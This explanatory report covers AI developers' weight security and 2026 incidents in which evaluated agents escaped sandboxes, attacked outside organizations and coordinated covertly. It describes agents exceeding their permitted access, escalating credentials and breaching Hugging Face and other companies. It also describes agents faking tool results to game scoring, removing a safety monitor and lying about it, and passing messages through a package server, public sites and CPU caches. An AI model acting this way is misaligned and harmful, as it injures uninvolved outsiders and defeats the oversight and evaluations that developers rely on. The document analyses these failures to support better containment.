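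When a developer evaluates such a model, the model is also a potential attacker on the developer's own machines. The ASL-3 list contains only people and organizations. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it also had to contend with the risk of its own models hacking their way out of its systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, lists weight security and sandboxed evaluations among the ways to block harmful actions by models.

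### The hardening of Anthropic's clusters

Anthropic had started to strengthen its defences in early April 2026. It judged that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its staff were also running autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring couldn't handle. The company gave security priority over other work, including research where necessary.

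This work included the cut in standing access mentioned earlier, which also covered systems with customer data. A program's account can be particularly dangerous because it can be used at any hour without anyone's approval, and code that escapes from a sandbox may inherit its permissions.

Because the clusters now block outbound traffic by default, somebody has to allow each kind of connection that a job needs. The 2025 controls restricted how fast data could leave. The new setting also restricts where data can go, so a thief has to find a permitted connection and stay within its limit. The protection therefore depends on which connections are permitted. If they include a public file-sharing service, a thief could use it too.

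Internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without this check, a storage server might accept a request just because it came from inside the company's network. An agent that escaped onto an evaluation host would still have to impersonate a service with permission to read weights. It could do that if it found the service's credentials on the host, which is another reason to keep them off evaluation machines.

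Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic later acknowledged that its work on containing and monitoring agents had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations.

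Anthropic announced further measures in November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

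Anthropic has also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. This would help protect research code and other secrets that are too small for bandwidth limits to protect well. Separate clusters could also keep evaluations away from the weights, provided the sandboxes stay outside the restricted cluster, because model-written code running inside it would already be past the outer boundary.

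### What the policy still requires

Anthropic could replace most of these controls without breaking its policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections. It names several safeguards against misuse but describes the protections for weights only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic may change the details as long as the replacements are at least as robust, so the policy doesn't specifically require bandwidth limits or approval by a second person.

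Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and it must track and report any significant change from the safeguards described in an earlier report. Outsiders can therefore follow changes in the controls it describes publicly, though it may redact details that would help an attacker.

The policy also separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself commits to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. If Anthropic had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

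### RAND's levels and the EU code

RAND, an American research organization, published its levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The ASL-3 standard lists that report among the guidance that Anthropic should follow where appropriate. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks |
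| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organizations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of these organizations in their top-priority operations |

ASL-3 covers organized crime, as SL3 does, but it covers fewer insider threats because it excludes those from employees who can get access to systems that handle the weights. SL4 is much more demanding than SL3, and it requires a developer to expect attacks designed specifically for its own systems, which ASL-3 does not cover.

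RAND judged in 2024 that developers couldn't yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Anthropic's policy includes "moonshot" research projects on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had launched these projects by April 2026, but they won't provide protection until they produce working controls.

RAND bases its security levels on attackers' capabilities, so a developer has to work out which level its evaluations need. An agent with strong hacking abilities might need SL4 defences even in a routine test, because it may be able to invent new attacks.

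The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act, deals with this problem more directly. Its security measures cover theft by outsiders and insiders, and it counts a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. It recommends sandboxing models to guard against this. It also recommends encrypting stored weights, limiting which people and programs can reach them, and restricting the output rate of interfaces with access to weights, which is similar to Anthropic's bandwidth limits. Developers may use other methods that achieve the same security goals, so the code doesn't require separate accelerators for evaluations.

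Anthropic's requirements for partners that host its models don't settle this point either. Anthropic asks for "logical separation", which normally means separation by software. A partner could probably meet that requirement on shared machines.

### Weight protections for Astra

OpenAI has published less about how it protects weights. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announces "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for the company's more capable models, but doesn't explain who can reach the weights, who holds the keys or whether OpenAI limits outbound bandwidth. *Path to Astra*, from September, describes isolation and network controls for training and adds no details about weights. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Astra's weights have stronger protection than Anthropic's.

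OpenAI is more specific about isolating evaluations. It now requires stronger sandboxes for workloads that run model-written code and for software that an attacker could take over through a model's output, which could include the evaluation program that reads an agent's replies. OpenAI has designed its network controls so that taking over one workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. The strictest safeguards apply to work with Astra and to all other cyber-related workloads.

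These rules lengthen the path from a sandbox to the weights, but they don't replace controls on the weights themselves, because an intruder who starts from an employee's laptop may never pass through an evaluation sandbox.

### Cost and criticism

Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require 5% to 10% of its employees, and in May 2025 it required 5.2%. The work in 2026 was more disruptive because it also delayed products and research. OpenAI wrote that its stronger environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of its workloads were still on hold in mid-August.

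Anthropic gives a related reason for not committing to SL4 unilaterally. It argues in its policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious concern about stopping development, but a weaker argument against better weight security, because a developer can often add controls while it keeps training, as Anthropic did for much of 2026.

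Critics object to how much the policy now leaves to Anthropic's judgment. The original version was built on if-then commitments, under which a model with certain abilities would trigger stricter safeguards, including protection against theft. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the third version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered Calvin by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including a delay to Mythos. Thezvi accepts that these were sacrifices, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* still calls the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

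These criticisms concern Anthropic's safety policy in general, not a specific control on weights. The clearest weakness in weight security is that Anthropic's own definition of ASL-3 doesn't cover threats from the insiders with the most direct access. Two employees working together could satisfy the approval rule, and the bandwidth limit would then have to slow them down long enough for someone else to notice.

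## OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation breakout

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test on models inside its research network when the agents got out of their sandboxes. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. They also took control of a cluster inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran with reduced safeguards, and no person directed the attack. The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a given piece of software, and they looked for ways to cheat.

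OpenAI's account doesn't mention any attack on a GPU or leak between GPUs. Dividing the GPUs more strictly wouldn't have helped, because the runs were connected through a server that supplies software packages.

### The intended design

Each run had its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python and a browser. OpenAI set the network rules outside the container, so taking over a container shouldn't have let an agent change them. Depending on the task, some runs were meant to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a cache that enforced central restrictions.

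Many runs also needed software packages. OpenAI didn't want containers to contact public package stores directly, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial product that downloads packages and keeps them for later requests. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the test environment could use the network only to install packages through this server.

Artifactory needed internet access to download the packages, so it was connected to both the sandboxes and the internet. The network rules kept agents off the internet only as long as the agents couldn't make Artifactory do anything except deliver packages.

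### From one run to another

The first known file that an agent wrote to Artifactory for its own purposes dates from April 20. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day, other agents began to find notes like this and add their own, using the server as a message board.

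The agents didn't have to break into anything to do this, because the shared credential for installing packages also let them write files.

By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them make Artifactory send requests to the internet. Some of the information they used came from the message board. The same day, other agents used the web cache to reach Hugging Face, where they logged in with credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence that this earlier activity was connected to the July attack.

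On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took over the package server. A previously unknown flaw let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's. They created their own accounts and ran commands on the server for several days, until the heavy activity crashed it late on July 4.

OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions. A rebuilt server came online early on July 6, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet through the server again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after it came back online, and had a new message board later that day.

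### Out of the sandbox and into other systems

On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine in which its sandbox ran. A second agent did the same that night and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls, the second boundary after the sandbox, blocked that attempt. But the controls had to allow traffic to the package server, Artifactory, and the agent then got out through it.

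The agents expected to find models, datasets or solutions related to their tasks on Hugging Face. On July 10, one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset there and posted them to the message board. On July 11, agents used two previously unknown flaws to read Hugging Face's own credentials and then run commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours after they first ran code on one server, they had administrator or host-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters.

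The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after Hugging Face shut the agents out. On July 13, agents had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator credentials and left copies of it in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. On July 19, agents in a different run, using a different unreleased model, found the key and made themselves administrators again.

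Agents then used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of one of Artifactory's containers and take over the machine it ran on. After that, they gained administrator access to the Kubernetes cluster, which supported OpenAI's sandboxes. They also created network entry points in OpenAI's cloud account that may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic.

### Why separate containers didn't separate the runs

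A container limits what a program can do on its own machine, but not what happens on a server that many containers are allowed to use. If one run can write to that server and another can read from it, the two runs can communicate even when their containers are on different machines and both work correctly.

The shared credential made this worse because Artifactory couldn't tell runs apart, and so couldn't limit each one to its own files. When agents escalated the credential to administrator access, they gained control of a server that all the other runs depended on.

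Removing the credential did not disconnect the runs, because the rebuilt server still accepted changes from all of them. Agents could create folders without logging in, and they wrote their messages in the folder names.

Even a server that accepts no files can reveal what its users are doing. Artifactory keeps the packages it has fetched, and agents could tell from these packages that other agents were running in parallel. This resembles the cache leaks between GPU tenants. Either a separate server for each run or a fixed set of packages that no run can change would prevent it.

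On July 9, agents replaced a trusted container image cached on the shared Artifactory server with one they controlled. Any later run that requested the trusted image could have received and executed theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, but the replacement could have let one evaluation take over part of another without connecting to it.

The runs were also connected through training. The research model was being trained while the first message board existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some unauthorized communication. Rebuilding the server deleted the messages, but the model could still use what it had learned, and its agents built the second board within days. A developer that finds a gap like this therefore has to check which models trained while the gap was open.

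#### The scale of the message board

The best figures on scale come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, all meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others.

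Impossible tasks drove much of this activity. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI, those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing tasks that can't be solved would therefore somewhat reduce agents' attempts to escape the sandbox, although a developer may not know in advance which ones they are.

Cooperation also made the test less reliable. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate flags, the secret answers that prove success. They expected the scoring program to also check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fake that evidence.

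METR found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it saw were small tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the generated flag. A score from such a run could overstate the model's ability to exploit the intended flaw.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour, mostly from July 7 to July 13. It didn't examine the July 19 intrusion, the full extent of the damage or OpenAI's fixes, and its work doesn't independently confirm what OpenAI reports about its own systems. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check OpenAI's main findings.

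### The missed warnings

An internal OpenAI team noticed parts of the problem in late May, when it saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool detected an agent scanning the research network for open services. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

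After the crash, another alert on July 5 led responders to unauthorized accounts and software on the server. They recognized that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. But the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI fixed the known flaws and restarted the tests two days later.

OpenAI therefore had the crucial information eight days before the July 5 response, but the people who decided whether to resume didn't receive it. The Stack, a technology news site, also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident.

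The delay on July 19 was shorter but still costly:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool reports unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage for them |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that hosts Artifactory |
| 16:35 | Agents start a container with privileged access in the cluster |
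| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The runs continued for 5 hours and 34 minutes after the first alert. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts, responders would have paused the runs at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, unless they could rule out a problem.

### What the agents reached

| System | What OpenAI reports |
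|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents ran code on 41 production servers, fully controlled at least one machine, read credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Modal, a cloud provider | Agents took over one customer's container and used it as a relay, without breaking Modal's own isolation |
| Other outside services | Agents used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services and only read data in two of them |
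| OpenAI's research systems | Agents controlled Artifactory and a cluster, and read 956 secrets |
| OpenAI's customer data and products | No effect |
| Model weights | No statement on whether agents could reach them |

The secrets included keys for Artifactory and credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, so a developer should keep them where the monitored systems can't access them.

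OpenAI's technical report discusses model weights only when describing the company's response. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the research model's workloads and locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference with the model and its derivatives. It then moved the affected checkpoints (saved versions of a model) to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began to replace the encryption keys.

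These steps don't show that anyone copied the weights. The statement about customer data doesn't establish whether anyone did, because weights aren't customer data. New encryption keys protect the files OpenAI still holds against someone who has an old key, but they couldn't protect a copy that someone had already taken.

On July 29, six days after reporting that all the workloads had been shut down, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same model family. The checkpoint had been used very little, which may be why OpenAI missed it earlier. To withdraw a model quickly, a developer needs a complete list of its checkpoints and where each one is running.

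### Whether the package server was necessary

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving agents access to a caching server was "entirely unnecessary". He proposed that agents request packages from a person or another agent outside the sandbox, who would put them where the sandbox could read but not change them.

OpenAI used the server because some tasks need packages, and it considered an internal copy safer and more reliable than letting every container contact the public stores. That is a good argument against direct access, but it doesn't explain why agents needed to write to the server or why the server had to fetch packages from the internet during a test.

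Keirstead's method would be slow if people handled every request. If 10,000 agents each asked for one package, reviewing the requests at one minute each would take about 167 hours of work. Software could approve routine requests much faster, but it would give agents another service to attack. Evaluators who know the tasks in advance can avoid most requests by preparing a fixed collection of packages.

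He also suggested a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. This would work for delivering packages, but the sandbox's output also has to go back to the model, and a diode couldn't replace the controls on that connection.

His third criticism was that OpenAI seemed not to be monitoring the environment at all. The August report shows that this was too strong, since security tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. But OpenAI wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors, an important kind of monitoring that checks a model's written reasoning, on these evaluations.

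On July 1, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj had argued in a talk for using microVMs as sandboxes. But microVMs wouldn't have stopped agents from leaving notes on Artifactory or using it to reach the internet, because the sandboxes were connected to that server by design.

### The new sandbox architecture

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and required a microVM for every workload in this research environment. It initially denied these workloads all outbound network access. It first cut them off from Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the environment, which closed the main path between the runs. OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised cluster and prevented workloads from creating new entry points from the internet.

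The longer-term design assumes that an agent may take over any single part of the system. For high-risk or untrusted code, it has these main layers:

1. The code runs in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
2. One set of network controls applies to the sandbox.
3. A separate set applies to the whole cluster, and workloads can't change it.
4. Supporting services are isolated, restricted or replaced, so that they don't offer an easier way out.
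5. Several monitoring systems look for attempts to get around the other layers.

The two network layers help only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently

But if both layers allow traffic to the same supporting server, and that server has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that gives access to the internet, the overall risk is still about 1%. The fourth layer is therefore essential. OpenAI still lets some high-risk workloads use a web cache, which needs the same scrutiny that Artifactory should have had.

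OpenAI is also building tools to find and stop evaluations by task, agent type or workload type. By November, research workloads could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

A fast stop command would have helped on July 19, but only after someone had decided to use it. It would have changed nothing on June 27, because the responders decided they didn't need to stop the run. The automatic stop and the 30-minute rule address that problem more directly.

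OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models during all training and evaluation that involves tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors, so they may do less well against new kinds of behaviour.

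OpenAI also found an easier precaution, which is to run agents with the instructions and control software from its products. In preliminary experiments, agents run this way were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This may suit tests that don't need the model in its least restricted form. It makes escape attempts less likely but doesn't block them, so the sandbox has to be just as strong.

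### The September escape

The new architecture failed within weeks. OpenAI had built what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved web pages that models can browse and search without touching live websites. On September 20, a model in a training run reached the live internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* describes the access as limited.

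As in July, the escape was through a supporting service. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had listed hardening such services among its changes. The response was much faster than in July. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused its frontier training until October 1.

*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* also reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website, hijacked a German-language site and used obscure websites to communicate with each other. These incidents strengthen the case for blocking the live internet completely, because agents can exchange messages through almost any public site that accepts text.

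#### Safety cases for training

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should document before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* borrows the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

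Several of the guidelines correspond closely to what went wrong in July. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main ones:

- Developers should have their own models attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service that a model could touch during training.
- They should store transcripts so that nobody can change them later.
- They should use live monitoring that can alert staff and pause a run automatically.

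The first guideline would have brought Artifactory into the tests. The second would protect the stored record from later changes, but it wouldn't correct a false tool result of the kind METR found, one that an agent produced before the system saved it.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is still working on the framework. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, although the attack on Hugging Face took place during evaluations. By October, OpenAI was using safety cases to decide whether training and evaluation could proceed, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

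#### What OpenAI's own attackers found

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its research environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, groups the results into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks.

In OpenAI's summary, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is weaker than a claim that no route existed. It means containment depended partly on the monitors noticing an attempt and on a person or automatic system stopping it in time.

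OpenAI asked agents in separate virtual machines to exchange secrets without a network. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing The Verge, reports that they did it by changing what was in a shared processor's cache and measuring how long data took to load. The papers on leaks between GPU partitions hadn't tested whether AI agents could set up a covert channel by themselves. The agents in OpenAI's test did so, though on a CPU rather than a GPU and after being told to try.

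Strict network rules wouldn't close such a channel. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI fixed flaws in several virtual machine programs and added monitoring for attempts to collaborate. Separate physical machines would be a firmer safeguard, as with GPUs.

Monitoring can fail too. The Vanguard USA reports that a GPT-6 Astra agent doing internal coding work removed a safety monitor and then lied about it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now combines sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers around whole clusters with monitoring and continuous attacks by its own models.

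OpenAI hasn't physically separated its data centers from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that this would require research teams at data centers around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI instead plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

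## Anthropic's 2026 test incidents and its rules for evaluators

OpenAI's July 21, 2026, disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, had a live connection, so the models didn't have to break out of a sandbox.

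Fortune (2026) identifies the partner as Irregular. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Irregular was also the outside testing company in incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

### What the models reached

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden flag. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the classifiers its products use to block hacking.

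Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found the three incidents in six of those runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident from January that its first search had missed.

| Model | How it reached the internet | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Directly from its container | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted a user's account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
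| Mythos 5 | With credentials it found during the exercise | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Through the machines it was supposed to attack | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's systems | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
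| Early version of Opus 4.6 | By the same route as the research model | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's details | The model used up its token budget |

The earliest of the three incidents in the July disclosure dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, while the January incident went unnoticed for about seven. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests, and the two organizations it had reached by July 30 hadn't detected the intrusions either. But the evidence was easy to find. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

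Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%. This rate doesn't show how often a model would attack outsiders if it had the chance, because many of the runs may have given the model no reason to look beyond its target. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic says the July cases ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, and that no model tried to copy itself out. The separation from production systems therefore seems to have held, but people outside the company were not protected.

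### Why the models kept going

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. It withdrew much of that explanation in September. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the surrounding context, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly identified only 1% as such. In replays where Anthropic added stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but was about as likely to continue.

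A line explicitly stating that a host was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The research model decided to stop in the original run, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Evaluators therefore can't count on a model to notice that a boundary is missing and act as if it were there.

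### Internet access on purpose

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a case in which it had intentionally given agents internet access, so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks.

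AISI found 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, spread over 10 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves nine runs for Mythos 5, which took part in 43:

9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21%

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that the outcome had sometimes depended on a person being alert. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later assessed the behaviour as severe.

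AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, and none tried to break out, but they still cooperated through GitHub, a website for sharing code. One agent left public messages there, and later agents found them and reused the accounts it had created.

AISI noticed the activity after three days, much sooner than Anthropic had. AISI's security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team found it through general security monitoring, and AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. If the agent had used only ordinary web connections, AISI might have taken longer to notice.

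The two cases need different remedies. Testing the network before each run would have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environment. At AISI, the same test would only have confirmed that internet access was working as planned. AISI needed to decide which connections the task required and block the rest.

### The rules for outside testers

On August 31, Anthropic published rules for every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. The rules apply in full when testers run cyber evaluations with their own sandboxes or agent software. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. It had paused outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models after the incidents and restarted them with the rules in place.

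| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default | An open connection made all four Anthropic incidents possible |
| The sandbox can reach only the model's API | A supporting service can become a way out, as OpenAI's package server did |
| API keys stay outside the sandbox | An agent that finds a key could use the model outside the monitored run |
| Testers check the configuration before every evaluation | Nobody noticed for months that Irregular's environment was open |
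| The model first tries to escape, under close supervision | The sandbox may contain an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's environment did |
| Testers confirm that each task is solvable | Agents look elsewhere when they can't reach the intended target |
| The prompt states what is in and out of scope | Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag |
| A live monitor ends any run that goes out of scope | The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and nobody intervened |

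Testers have to check the configuration of every machine the agent can reach. Only Opus 4.7 had a direct connection from its own container. The research model connected through its targets, so checking only the sandbox would have missed that route.

A program outside the sandbox can add the API key to each request, so the agent never sees it. Human attackers also target keys. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. That key gave access only to public models, but a stolen key to a pre-release model without cyber safeguards would be much more dangerous.

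**Solvable tasks.** Two of the four incidents started when a task became impossible partway through. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 cut off its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It then tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software, and seven later attempts also failed.

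A check before the run might not have caught either problem, but a working way to give up probably would have helped. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to stop if the environment had failed, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. At AISI, faulty prompts, which are easier to find in advance, led some agents to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed.

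Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if somebody has left a connection open, while the second becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Instructions lose force during a long run, however. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope into replays of the Mythos 5 run and counted how often the model stopped:

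| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The Mythos 5 run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a single statement at the beginning may not be enough. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a later experiment in which Anthropic deliberately left weaknesses in 26 sandboxes. Explaining the sandbox and its rules to the models cut the number of times they left it by 68% to 96%. With this explanation, Mythos 5 still left the sandbox in almost a quarter of the tests.

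A live monitor has to act before a harmful command runs. Mythos 5's package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time. Anthropic's own monitor blocks the harmful action, ends the task and alerts a person.

In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on that model's reasoning and classed the environment as simulated. Anthropic therefore has good reason to ask testers to monitor actions and network traffic as well as reasoning, since a rule that flags any connection to an unlisted address doesn't depend on how the model interprets its environment.

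### Realism against containment

A sealed environment can make a model look less capable than it is. Human attackers download tools, look up documentation and search for known flaws, and a model that can't do these things may fail a task it could complete in the real world. A developer that relies on the result to choose safeguards may choose weaker ones than the model needs.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the experiment Clubic describes, the four newest models raised the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of the scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic says such suspicion makes it harder to predict how a model will behave in real use, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A crude imitation of the internet could make models more likely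 to suspect a test.

An open environment gives the tester a more accurate score, but it exposes people who never agreed to take part to risks such as data loss. In these cases, the risk fell on a company's users and on a project that the public relied on and that may have been run by an unpaid maintainer. This is a strong reason to keep internet access off unless a test clearly needs it, and AISI now requires its staff to justify access in each case.

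Many tests don't require a strict choice between the two. A fixed set of packages and a store of saved web pages like OpenAI's may be enough. Some tests may need a live service that nobody can copy well. AISI is building finer network controls for its simulated networks. When a test of a pre-release model needs the internet, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

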